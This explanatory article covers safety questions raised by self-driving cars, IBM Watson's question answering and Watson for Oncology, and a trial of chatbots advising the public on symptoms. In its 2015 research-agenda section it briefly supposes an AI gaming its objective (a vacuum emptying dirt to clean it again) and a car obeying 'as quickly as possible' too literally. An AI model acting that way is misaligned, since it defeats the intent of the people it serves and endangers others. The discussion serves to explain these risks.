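# Safety questions raised by early self-driving cars and question-answering systems such as IBM Watson

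## How self-driving cars and Watson work, and what people feared

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving. IBM Watson is a question-answering system, which means it takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, while a search engine returns a list of documents. It became famous in February 2011, when American television showed it beating two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Both are narrow AI, meaning software that performs one kind of task and cannot apply that skill to unrelated ones.

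Engineers first showed both technologies in public demonstrations, then deployed them for regular use by people who had not built them. A demonstration's organisers choose the route or the questions, engineers stand close by, and a failure causes little more than embarrassment. On a city street or in a hospital, nobody has arranged the conditions to suit the machine, and an error can injure someone who never agreed to take part.

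The best-known demonstrations of self-driving cars were the contests that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held in 2004, 2005 and 2007. No vehicle finished the first race, across the Mojave Desert. Five finished the 2005 desert course, and in 2007 several drove through a mock town among other traffic. Google started its self-driving project in 2009 and hired engineers from the contest teams. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona.

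### How the car drives

Most automated driving software runs through a series of stages many times a second. Suppose a van is double-parked ahead and a cyclist is riding up behind it.

A self-driving car first senses its surroundings. Cameras record colour and shape, so they can detect the state of a traffic light. Radar sends out radio waves to measure the distance and speed of whatever reflects them, and it works well in fog. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Many driverless cars also compare these readings with a detailed stored map to work out their position.

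Next, neural networks sort the readings into objects. Developers train these networks on large numbers of labelled images and scans. For each object, the networks output a position, a size, a speed and a label such as "van" or "cyclist", usually with a probability attached. The software then predicts where each object will go over the next few seconds. The cyclist will probably swing out around the van but might brake behind it, so the software keeps several possible paths and weights them by likelihood. A wrong label can make these predictions wrong. If the network labels the cyclist a pedestrian, the software will assume walking speed and expect the lane to be empty when the cyclist is about to enter it.

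The planner then compares the car's possible manoeuvres, scoring each for collision risk, compliance with traffic rules and comfort, and picks one, such as slowing down to let the cyclist go first. The last stage turns that plan into steering, braking and acceleration. Some developers now train a single network across several of these stages, which can improve the driving but leaves engineers fewer intermediate results to inspect after a mistake.

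### Levels, conditions and fallback

Cars differ greatly in how much of this work the software does and who is responsible for the rest. Engineers, lawyers and regulators mostly describe these differences with a six-level scale from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers.

| Level | SAE's name | Who drives | Who takes over when the software cannot continue |
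|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Human | Human |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Human, while software either steers or controls speed | Human |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Human, who supervises while software steers and controls speed | Human |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Software, under stated conditions | Human, on request |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Software, under stated conditions | Software |
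| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Software, wherever a human could drive | Software |

The important dividing line for safety is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the human must watch the road the whole time. People commonly call Level 2 products driver assistance, although SAE uses that term only for Level 1. From Level 3 up, SAE calls the hardware and software an automated driving system, meaning that together they can do all of the driving on a sustained basis. Driverless taxis are Level 4. The level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a motorway and Level 0 in town.

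SAE International also defines the levels by the role designers expect each party to play, regardless of what that party actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while the software controls the speed still counts as the driver. This rule is sensible for a taxonomy, but it means that "Level 2" doesn't indicate whether real drivers pay attention.

The "stated conditions" in the table are called the operational design domain. Newly Possible's plain-language glossary, *Driving Automation Definitions*, defines it as when and where a feature is specifically designed to function. A domain might cover the streets of one city district, below a certain speed, outside heavy snow. Waymo's early service had such a domain, which was undemanding because the roads around Phoenix are wide and sunny.

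A self-driving car needs a fallback, a response for when conditions change or parts break and it cannot continue normally. At Level 3, the software prompts a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. At Level 4, it must reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition without help, meaning a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash. In SAE's example, a driverless car in a city centre suffers a system failure, switches on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons assistance. SAE's definition also allows a much cruder response, stopping in the lane. SAE treats driving and fallback as separate abilities, and a system may drive well but handle fallback poorly.

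### How Watson answered a question

Watson ran on an architecture that IBM named DeepQA. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) described it in detail while the team was still preparing for the *Jeopardy!* match. An older IBM system had been among the better ones in government-sponsored tests, but it answered only 13 percent of a sample of *Jeopardy!* clues correctly. After months of failing to improve on it with published algorithms, the team stopped looking for one good method and built DeepQA to run more than 100 techniques side by side. No single component could decide the answer alone. Each produced scores, and a trained model learned how much weight to give each component.

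Watson first analyzed the question. It parsed the grammar and looked for the focus, the part of the clue that an answer could replace to make a complete statement. In one clue from the paper, "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", the focus is "He". Many clues also name the type of thing wanted ("this maneuver", "this country"), but about 12 percent give only a pronoun or no hint at all, so the software had to infer the type from context.

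The second step generated candidate answers. Watson searched its stored encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and databases (it had no internet connection during play) and extracted several hundred possible answers. For this clue, one retrieved passage was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974", and both names became candidates. The team aimed for breadth at this stage because Watson could not choose an answer later if it was missing here. For about 85 percent of questions, the correct answer was among the top 250 candidates. A lightweight filter then cut the list to roughly 100.

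Evidence scoring was the third step and took most of the computing. Watson searched again with each candidate added to the query, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the passages that came back. One program counted the words that the clue and the passage shared, giving rare words more weight. Another measured the longest stretches of similar text, such as the date. Ford and Nixon scored almost equally on both, since both names occur in the same sentence. A third program compared the logical structure of the clue and the passage. Nixon scored higher because the program identified him as the person who received the pardon, which is what the clue asks for.

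In the final step, Watson merged candidate answers that were different names for the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined all the scores into a ranking. A model trained on past questions with known answers set the weight of each score. This produced a best answer and an estimate of the chance that it was right, and Watson pressed its buzzer only when that estimate was high enough.

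Watson weighed many kinds of evidence, which helped most when the obvious answer was wrong. For example, a simple search for the country that shares Chile's longest land border favours Bolivia, because newspapers have written so much about a border dispute between the two. Watson's geographical evidence and its more reliable sources pointed to Argentina, the correct answer. Ferrucci and colleagues could display a profile of the support for each candidate by type of evidence, so a person could see why one answer had beaten another.

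### The match, and the move into medicine

Answering a question took two hours on a single processor but three to five seconds on 2,500 cores, which was fast enough to play. By 2010 Watson was attempting about 70 percent of clues and getting about 85 percent of those right, and it won 64 percent of its practice games against former contestants.

Watson's televised opponents were stronger. Ken Jennings had won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter had won more than $3 million on the show. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalled that they played Watson at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown, New York, on January 14, 2011. The broadcast followed a month later. Watson finished the first of the two games with $35,734, Rutter with $10,400 and Jennings with $4,800, according to the Associated Press (2011). PBS (2011) gave the combined totals as $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for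 Rutter.

The most discussed moment was Watson's error on the last clue of the first game. The category was "US Cities", and the clue described a city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The correct answer was Chicago. Watson answered Toronto, followed by five question marks to show its low confidence, according to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*. It could not stay silent because every player must respond to the last clue.

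The match showed that a machine could quickly handle puns, indirect phrasing and a huge range of subjects, which the systems of five years earlier could not do. But two games are a tiny sample, and bets on a few clues can decide them. Ferrucci and colleagues had warned beforehand that such a contest could not give a statistically meaningful measure of question answering. IBM and the producers had also agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound or needed spoken instructions. Watson could trigger its buzzer within about eight milliseconds of the signal, faster than human reflexes allow, so part of its winning margin came from buzzer speed.

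IBM had commercial uses in mind from the start, and the 2010 paper already listed medicine among the fields it was exploring. There was some evidence that the DeepQA architecture could be adapted to other tasks. The team had tried it on questions from the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running research competition with plainer questions than the quiz. In the first experiment, a system that got more than half of *Jeopardy!* clues right got only about 35 percent of these. After the engineers added components for the new task and retrained the ranking, it got more than 60 percent right. IBM could fairly read this as proof of flexibility, but it was just as much a warning. Accuracy had fallen sharply on a similar task until specialists did further work, and both tasks consisted of short factual questions with known answers, which are very different from decisions about a patient's treatment.

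The company nevertheless hoped to sell the technology to hospitals and call centres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Watson wins ‘Jeopardy!’ finale; Ken Jennings welcomes ‘our new computer overlords’* (2011). Society for Science's *Watson a game-changer for science* describes how the physician Herbert Chase had medical students at Columbia University feed Watson patients' symptoms, laboratory results and family histories as if they were clues. In the same article, Ferrucci replies "Not even close" to the question of whether Watson understood language as well as people do. In February 2013 IBM announced the first commercial application, for lung cancer treatment decisions at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York.

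Today's chatbots work differently. They run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one. Further training, partly on people's ratings of its replies, teaches the model to respond to requests. Given the clue about the pardon, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before the final answer, but they generate those steps in the same way. The model does not compile a list of rival candidates, and it retrieves no passages unless the developer has connected it to a search tool. What it has learned about Nixon is spread across billions of numerical weights. The probabilities describe which words are likely to follow, so a likely sentence can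 still be false. Language models can handle a far wider range of requests than DeepQA, such as explaining a blood test, answering follow-up questions and rewriting the explanation for a child, none of which DeepQA could do.

### What researchers feared in 2015

By 2015 several companies were testing self-driving cars on public roads, but public discussion of AI risk focused on a more remote danger, that machines smarter than people would escape control. Two texts published that year also addressed nearer problems. In the essay *Rise of Concerns About AI*, the computer scientists Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz (2015) supported continued study of superintelligence but urged their colleagues to concentrate on systems that were about to make high-stakes decisions. They named five kinds of risk: programming errors, cyberattacks, instructions that a machine carries out too literally, the sharing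 of control between people and machines, and effects on jobs and wealth. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015 and was the basis for an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. Both texts are research agendas and report no experiments, so they are evidence only of what informed people expected.

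Many of the examples involved cars. To illustrate literal obedience, Dietterich and Horvitz imagined a passenger who tells a car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car drives at 125 miles per hour. They concluded that a system has to work out what people intend and know when to stop and ask. A taxi company can easily prevent this particular accident by capping the speed and letting the passenger choose only the destination. Engineers face a harder version of the problem, because they have to state in numbers what good driving is.

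Russell and colleagues gave that problem a more exact form. A proof that a system is safe, they explained, has the shape

*if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.*

Even if such a proof is flawless, the system can still do harm, because the assumptions φ may be false in the real world or the requirements ψ may be the wrong ones. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to collect as much dirt as possible might empty its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt again. An operational design domain is in effect an attempt to write down φ for a car and keep the car in conditions where φ holds. But φ also has to cover how other people behave, and no company can restrict its service to streets where everyone is predictable.

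Proofs are harder to get for systems that learn. Statistical theory can guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a system that learns from examples will have an error rate of no more than ε. But these guarantees mostly assume that the examples are drawn independently from one unchanging source, and traffic doesn't meet that assumption. Russell and colleagues noted that even when it holds, a meaningful guarantee requires a prohibitively large number of examples. They suggested proving something weaker, that the system acts correctly given the information it has. Such a proof would not rule out a crash caused by a car's network mislabelling a cyclist.

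The two texts differ slightly on shared control. Russell and colleagues thought it might be desirable to keep meaningful human control over vehicles, and called automated cars a test-bed for ways of handing control back and forth. Dietterich and Horvitz were warier. They pointed to airline accidents in which pilots had misunderstood the situation when they took over from the autopilot, and argued that an operator who has not been paying very close attention will lack the detailed understanding needed to decide well. They proposed using more AI, in software that anticipates when a person will have to step in and supplies the necessary information in time. This was the best-supported of the fears of 2015, because aviation had decades of experience with the problem. SAE's standard now includes a very different remedy, which is that designers of Level 4 and 5 systems may choose to bar people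 in the car from taking over, to reduce the risk of a crash.

Only Russell and colleagues discussed liability. They wrote, half-jokingly, that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 yearly road deaths in the United States, the makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits and no thank-you notes. The people saved would never know it, but those killed would be identifiable and have families. Russell and colleagues asked which legal framework would best secure the benefits, whether AI needed its own law, and whether national standards should govern trade-offs such as a small chance of injuring a person against a near-certain and large material cost. They left these questions open, but mentioned legal scholar Ryan Calo's proposal for a federal commission on robotics.

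Question answering received far less attention than self-driving cars. Neither text discusses Watson, and Russell and colleagues mention question-answering systems only in a list of the field's successes. The nearest thing to a warning is in a short video that accompanied Dietterich and Horvitz's essay, where Dietterich said that a system that makes medical recommendations has to be ready for a patient with a new disease. He called such "unknown unknowns" the big challenge. The neglect is understandable, since a wrong answer reaches a patient only if a person believes it, while a car can hit someone directly. But it left hospitals adopting the technology with less guidance than the companies building self-driving cars had.

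Even for cars, nobody in 2015 had said how many miles without a death would be enough, or who should count them. It was also unclear what a regulator should see before a system went into service, and what a company would have to disclose after an accident. The proposals for human oversight assumed that people would stay attentive, which the aviation record gave reason to doubt. But if Dietterich and Horvitz were right that existing technology could save many thousands of lives on the roads and in medicine, waiting for better answers would also lead to preventable deaths.

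## Test scores and real use: Watson in cancer care

IBM brought Watson to hospitals with an impressive record for accuracy, the share of questions a system answers correctly. Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, and cancer treatment doesn't have one. Two good oncologists may treat the same patient differently, and nobody can observe how the patient would have fared under the other plan. Researchers who tested Watson in hospitals therefore mostly measured concordance, the share of cases in which its recommendation agrees with the choice of a particular group of experts. Neither accuracy nor concordance measures benefit to patients, meaning whether they live longer or suffer less because their doctors used Watson.

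Benefit to patients is much harder to measure than agreement with doctors, which can be measured in a few weeks from old medical records. To measure benefit, researchers have to treat some patients with the system's help and similar patients without it, then follow both groups, often for years in the case of cancer. IBM and its partners published many agreement figures, but the hospitals that bought Watson hoped it would help patients. Watson's accuracy had also fallen sharply when IBM first moved it from quiz clues to plainer factual questions.

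### The MD Anderson project

The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston started working with IBM in 2012. They originally planned for Watson to look for the best options, such as clinical trials, for patients with leukemia, according to Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. The plan grew to include lung cancer. Watson would analyze existing medical records to help doctors advise on care and match patients with trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017).

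The system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, never went into use. Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* reports that MD Anderson had spent $62.1 million on it, and that it could not work with current patient data because nobody had updated it for the hospital's new patient record software. The hospital put the project on hold in late 2016, and the university system made an audit public in January 2017.

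That audit examined how MD Anderson had bought Watson, not the quality of the system's medical advice. Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* gives the audit's full title, which begins "Special Review of Procurement Procedures". The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017) reported that the auditors found the hospital had skirted the university's purchasing rules. A spokeswoman told Xconomy that the university was still seeking partners for similar work and would not exclude earlier ones.

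Still, the problem with the record software would have stopped even a system that gave perfect advice. Watson received each *Jeopardy!* clue as clean text, but a hospital system has to read a patient's whole file, and the file's format changes when the hospital buys new software.

### How Watson for Oncology worked

Watson for Oncology got much further. According to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), IBM made a deal with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in 2012 to train it and began selling it in Asia a few years later, when it covered only a handful of cancers. By 2018, it covered 13 cancers and was in use at 230 hospitals. Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018) put the number of patients at more than 84,000.

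A doctor or nurse typed in the patient's details, such as age, cancer stage, test results and earlier treatments. Watson then listed treatments in three colours. Green meant "recommended", yellow meant "for consideration", and red meant "not recommended", usually because of a specific danger to the patient or strong evidence against the treatment. It also attached journal articles and passages from guidelines to the options.

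Watson searched the literature, but its standard of correctness came from a set of training cases, as Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) explain in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had supplied the preferred treatments. A user could easily assume that the ranking came from those articles instead. Outsiders could not check how much weight the doctors' preferences carried against the published evidence, because IBM kept the scoring method confidential, as Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019) noted in *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*.

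### How often doctors agreed with Watson

Most of the published studies followed the same plan. A hospital team, typically surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists, chose a treatment for each patient. Someone entered the patient's details into Watson, and the researchers checked where the team's choice appeared on its list. They usually counted a green or yellow choice as agreement, and one that was red or missing from the list as disagreement.

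*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine such studies from China, India and South Korea, with 2,463 patients in all. None was a randomized trial. The main result was 81.5 percent agreement, from 1,807 patients in eight of the studies. When Zhou and colleagues counted only the green list, they could use all nine studies, and agreement fell to 52.7 percent. The extra study accounts for only a minor part of that drop. In the seven studies with complete data, agreement was 84.1 percent for green and yellow together and 55.2 percent for green alone.

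The table gives agreement for the four main cancers, calculated from the patient counts in the meta-analysis.

| Cancer | Doctors' choice was on the green list | Doctors' choice was on the green or yellow list |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 61% | 89% |
| Colorectal | 55% | 85% |
| Lung | 36% | 80% |
| Stomach | 30% | 58% |

The right-hand column is a generous measure, because adding treatments to the yellow list can raise agreement but never lower it. A program that put every known treatment on that list would agree with every doctor. The green list is a stricter test, though it can be too strict. Kim and colleagues found that Korean doctors chose a green option for only 46.4 percent of their 69 patients with colorectal cancer, and a green or yellow one for 87.0 percent. Yet the doctors' choices complied with American guidelines in 97.1 percent of cases. The guidelines allow several drug combinations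 for many patients, and the doctors and Watson ranked the permitted ones differently.

Researchers also left out patients whom Watson could not handle. In a Chinese study of lung cancer that Zhou and colleagues included, Watson did not support 33 of the 182 patients. Agreement among the remaining 149 was 65.8 percent. If the 33 had counted as failures, agreement would have been about 54 percent. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of the advice Watson gave, but a hospital deciding whether to buy Watson would want the lower number.

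Agreement between Watson and doctors varied widely from place to place. For stomach cancer, *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reported 54.5 percent agreement among 235 patients in Qingdao, China. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) reported 87.7 percent among 65 patients in Incheon, South Korea. Agreement on the green list was similar, at 43.0 percent in Qingdao and 41.5 percent in Incheon, so the difference came from the yellow list. The Korean figure is also less certain because the paper states in one place that the doctors had already made their recommendations when Watson analyzed the cases, and in another that they made the final decision with reference to Watson's options. If they did refer to Watson's options, some of the agreement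 may be due to its influence on them.

*Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* (Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues, 2023), a later and broader review, covered 31 studies, 23 of them on Watson. It lists agreement rates for colorectal cancer from 48.9 to 91 percent. In a Chinese breast cancer study it includes, agreement was 77 percent for treatment given after surgery but 27.5 percent once the cancer had spread. The colorectal range is probably exaggerated, because Zhou and colleagues record that the study with the lowest figure reported only its green-list matches separately, while the 91 percent figure includes yellow-list matches.

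### Why agreement is not correctness

Suppose that each of 100 patients has one best treatment, and that the doctors and the software each choose it for 80 of them. If they make the same mistakes on the same 20 patients, they agree on all 100. If they make mistakes on different patients, they agree on only 60. The software is equally accurate in both cases. The hospital might even benefit more from the second case, because a disagreement gives someone a reason to review the treatment choice. A Dutch company that worked with IBM to introduce Watson in hospitals told STAT that it had no interest in concordance and wanted to know whether the system would challenge doctors' thinking.

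Doctors and Watson sometimes make the same error. Suwanvecho and colleagues describe a patient in Bangkok with stage IIIB rectal cancer. The doctors chose radiation with an infusion of fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug. Watson recommended nearly the same treatment, but with a course of fluorouracil and leucovorin first. A panel of oncologists who reviewed the case in 2019 judged both plans out of date, although the plans may have been standard when the patient was treated a year or two earlier. The panel reviewed the case only because the plans differed slightly. The researchers would have recorded identical plans as a match, and nobody would have examined them.

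Conversely, two sound plans can count as a disagreement because they use different drugs. Doctors in China often treat stomach cancer with oxaliplatin and S-1, an oral chemotherapy drug. American doctors use fluorouracil or capecitabine instead of S-1, and Watson did not list the Chinese combination. In Qingdao, 55 of the 235 patients received it. Tian and colleagues calculated that if Watson had offered it as a reasonable alternative, agreement would have risen from 54.5 to 77.9 percent without any change in patients' treatment. In Incheon, the doctors' choice was not on the green list in 38 cases, and in half of these the patient received S-1 alone after surgery.

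Some disagreements did involve dangerous advice. Zhou and colleagues describe a lung cancer patient who also had active tuberculosis. Watson recommended the standard chemotherapy and radiation, which could have let the tuberculosis spread and kill the patient, so the doctors treated the infection first. In another case, Watson ruled out a drug combination because of one poor kidney test. The team repeated the test a week later, got a normal enough result and gave the drugs. In an agreement score, each of these cases counts as one disagreement, the same as a case involving S-1.

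Hospitals could also raise the score by correcting the software. Aikemu, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, compared Watson with a team in Shanghai on 250 patients. The team and the staff who ran Watson did not see each other's choices, which is a better design than most. After the first 100 patients, the researchers reviewed the disagreements and suggested changes, most of which the suppliers adopted. Overall agreement was 91 percent. It rose over time in most treatment groups but fell in three among the last 50 patients. Some of the changes fixed real faults, such as Watson listing irinotecan for certain patients after surgery when Chinese and American guidelines no longer recommended it. But rising agreement is weak evidence of improvement, since software will agree more with doctors who have just corrected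 it.

The Thai study was the best test of quality because Suwanvecho and colleagues did not treat the doctors' decisions as the correct answers. They took treatments that doctors at Bumrungrad International Hospital chose in 2017 and 2018 for breast, colon, lung and rectal cancer, and paired each with a green option from Watson. They used only cases in which Watson's options were available in Thailand, so missing drugs did not affect the comparison. Where the two treatments differed, a panel of experienced oncologists rated both without knowing which came from Watson.

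The treatments were identical in 166 of the study's 313 pairs, so the panel did not review those. Of the other 147, the panel accepted both treatments in 53, rejected only Watson's in 47, only the doctors' in 19, and both in 28. It therefore found Watson's treatment unacceptable in 75 of the 313 pairs (24 percent) and the doctors' in 47 (15 percent). Watson did worst in lung cancer, where the panel rejected only its treatment 19 times and only the doctors' 4 times. In breast cancer the two were nearly even, at 18 and 15.

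These figures are biased in both directions. "Acceptable" meant consistent with the hospital's own practice, which favoured its doctors. But IBM Watson Health paid for the study and employed several of its authors, and any error in the 166 identical pairs stayed hidden. Even so, the results suggest that Watson was worse than the doctors at a good private hospital but still useful. In the 19 pairs where the panel rejected only the doctors' treatment, Watson's option might have helped. In one of these, the doctors had prescribed only a hormone drug for a woman with breast cancer, but the panel thought her large tumour needed chemotherapy.

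Doctors would not necessarily have taken such advice. In one study that Oehring and colleagues review, seeing Watson's options changed only 5 percent of treatment decisions. Suwanvecho and colleagues concluded that future studies should compare doctors with and without the software's help. Researchers have since used this design to study chatbots.

Two studies linked agreement with Watson's advice to better outcomes, but they don't show that the software helped patients. In Qingdao, patients whose treatment agreed with Watson's advice survived for an average of 30.0 months, against 16.4 months for the rest. The doctors had made their decisions without Watson, and the researchers entered the patients' details afterwards, so the software could not have extended anyone's life. The groups also differed from the start, with about 21 percent of patients in the agreement group having stage I or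 II cancer, compared with 8 percent of the others. The difference in survival remained when Tian and colleagues adjusted for stage, but patients with unusual complications often need unusual treatments, and adjusting for a few recorded variables can't fully correct for that. Aikemu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Shanghai and thought that older age and more complex disease had probably played a crucial role. Kim and colleagues wrote of their own results that the agreement rate does not represent a clinical benefit.

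### The internal slides

In July 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on two internal IBM slide presentations. Andrew Norden, an oncologist who was then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, had given them in June and July 2017, and many of the division's managers had received them. The slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" that customers and IBM's medical specialists had identified.

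In the best-known example, Watson recommended chemotherapy and the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding, and its label carries a prominent warning against giving it to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the recommendation came from a test of the system and did not concern a real patient. The slides did not mention harm to any patient, but this is only somewhat reassuring, because Norden was discussing the product's quality and nothing in STAT's account suggests that he had looked for injuries. The Thai panel later rejected a combination containing bevacizumab for a patient with advanced lung cancer, partly because of the bleeding risk.

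Norden put much of the blame on how IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering had trained the system. They had used "synthetic" cases, patients whom doctors and engineers had made up. By July 2017 there were 635 of these for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer, and nobody had consulted statisticians about how many were needed. One or two doctors had chosen the preferred treatments for each type of cancer, and some of their choices departed from national guidelines.

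IBM had publicly described Watson's training differently. A product description from February 2017 referred to "thousands of historical cases", and in 2018 John Kelly, a senior vice president, said that Watson had taken in data on all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's historical patients and their results. Researchers believed this as late as 2019, when Kim and colleagues attributed some of Watson's disagreements with Korean doctors to its training on thousands of real cases from the hospital.

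Norden was just as critical of the agreement studies. He wrote that their design "makes negative findings unlikely" and that sophisticated customers would demand evidence that Watson saved money or improved care. He thought the current version was unlikely to do either. But he advised against a rigorous study at that point, because IBM was already selling the product around the world and a bad result could be "embarrassing at best" and seriously damage the business at worst. A doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida told IBM that the hospital had bought Watson for marketing and could not use it for most cases.

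In defense of the product, IBM told STAT that it had released 11 software updates in the past year, including national guidelines for several cancers. HealthExec reported IBM's complaint that the article was out of date. Memorial Sloan Kettering said the developers had started with real records in 2014 but used hypothetical cases because old records reflect old standards of care, and invented cases could cover a wider range of treatments than its doctors had used.

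That defence is plausible, and some outside experts told STAT that hypothetical cases might work well if they resembled real patients. One of them, Jonathan Chen of Stanford University, said he would want to see that checked. STAT saw only portions of the slides, which record one senior executive's assessment shortly before he left for another company. But he was addressing colleagues who could correct him, and IBM did not dispute in its reply that the slides were genuine.

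### Data, design or marketing

Poor training data explains part of the trouble. A few hundred cases cannot cover the variety of real patients. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient produce 1,024 combinations, more than the number of lung cancer training cases, and Watson's breast cancer module considered 270 attributes. A system trained on so few examples would probably miss rare but dangerous combinations, such as a bleeding patient and a drug that worsens bleeding.

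But more data from the same hospital would not have solved the problems in Asia. If IBM had trained Watson on every patient Memorial Sloan Kettering had ever treated, it would still have been unlikely to recommend S-1, which American doctors don't routinely use, and the data would not have shown what a Korean insurer covered. These faults came from Watson's design, which started from an architecture for finding answers already written down. The choice of a cancer treatment also depends on cost, the patient's wishes and medical details that may not be in the form.

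Simpler systems scored at least as high on agreement with doctors, IBM's favoured measure. OncoDoc, a French system that follows decision trees drawn from treatment guidelines, reached 93.4 percent agreement with hospital teams on breast cancer, and the British system MATE reached 93.2 percent. Watson's best-known breast cancer result, from India, was about 93 percent, according to Oehring and colleagues. The patients differed, so these numbers can't rank the systems, but nothing in them suggests that Watson's more elaborate technology increased agreement. Norden proposed, among other remedies, basing Watson's advice on standard guidelines and adapting them to each location, which would have made Watson more like its simpler rivals. A fixed rule against giving bevacizumab to bleeding patients would have prevented its most notorious error.

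Marketing explains how a product with these faults reached 230 hospitals. In *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), consultants at Advisory Board said they could not judge Watson's technical details, but saw over-marketing and premature deployment, an old problem in AI. They advised hospitals to make sellers demonstrate a system on the hospital's own data, under realistic conditions, before committing to it. Such a test would have revealed the missing drugs within weeks, but not whether patients did better.

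Of the three explanations, marketing probably mattered most. New medical products often have bad data and awkward designs, and careful trials are meant to find these faults before many patients depend on the product. IBM sold Watson before such trials, and from then on a trial could only threaten sales, as Norden's advice shows. Regulation gave hospitals little protection, since US law exempts some software that advises doctors from review as a medical device. In 2021 Zhou and colleagues were still calling for large randomized trials of Watson for Oncology. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

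## Correct answers and useful advice: chatbots and the public

Watson for Oncology advised doctors, who supplied the medical facts it needed and could recognise a bad recommendation, whereas chatbots advise anyone who asks. By January 2026 more than 40 million people a day were using OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT for health information, according to a company report described in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). Most of them have no medical training, yet they must decide which symptoms to mention and what to do about a reply that may list several possible illnesses.

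A system can answer a complete, well-posed question correctly and still fail a person who leaves out a symptom or misreads the reply. Medical exams can't detect this failure because each question contains every fact needed to answer it, and nobody has to act on the answer.

### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much accuracy is lost this way. The team, based mainly at the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all leading language models at the time. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two written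 scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-level scale from self-care to an ambulance. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering in each case. The scenarios also included irrelevant details about the patient's lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

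Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

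The result for conditions is more striking, but the level of care matters more for safety, and the models were mediocre at judging it even without users. Llama 3 alone was right in only 48.8 percent of cases, which was not significantly better than the people who used it. Better communication would have done little to fix that part of the problem.

### Where the conversations failed

The researchers also checked how often each chatbot mentioned a relevant condition at any point in its conversations with participants.

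| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The drop between the two columns suggests that participants did not tell the models everything they needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the chatbot was likely to discuss.

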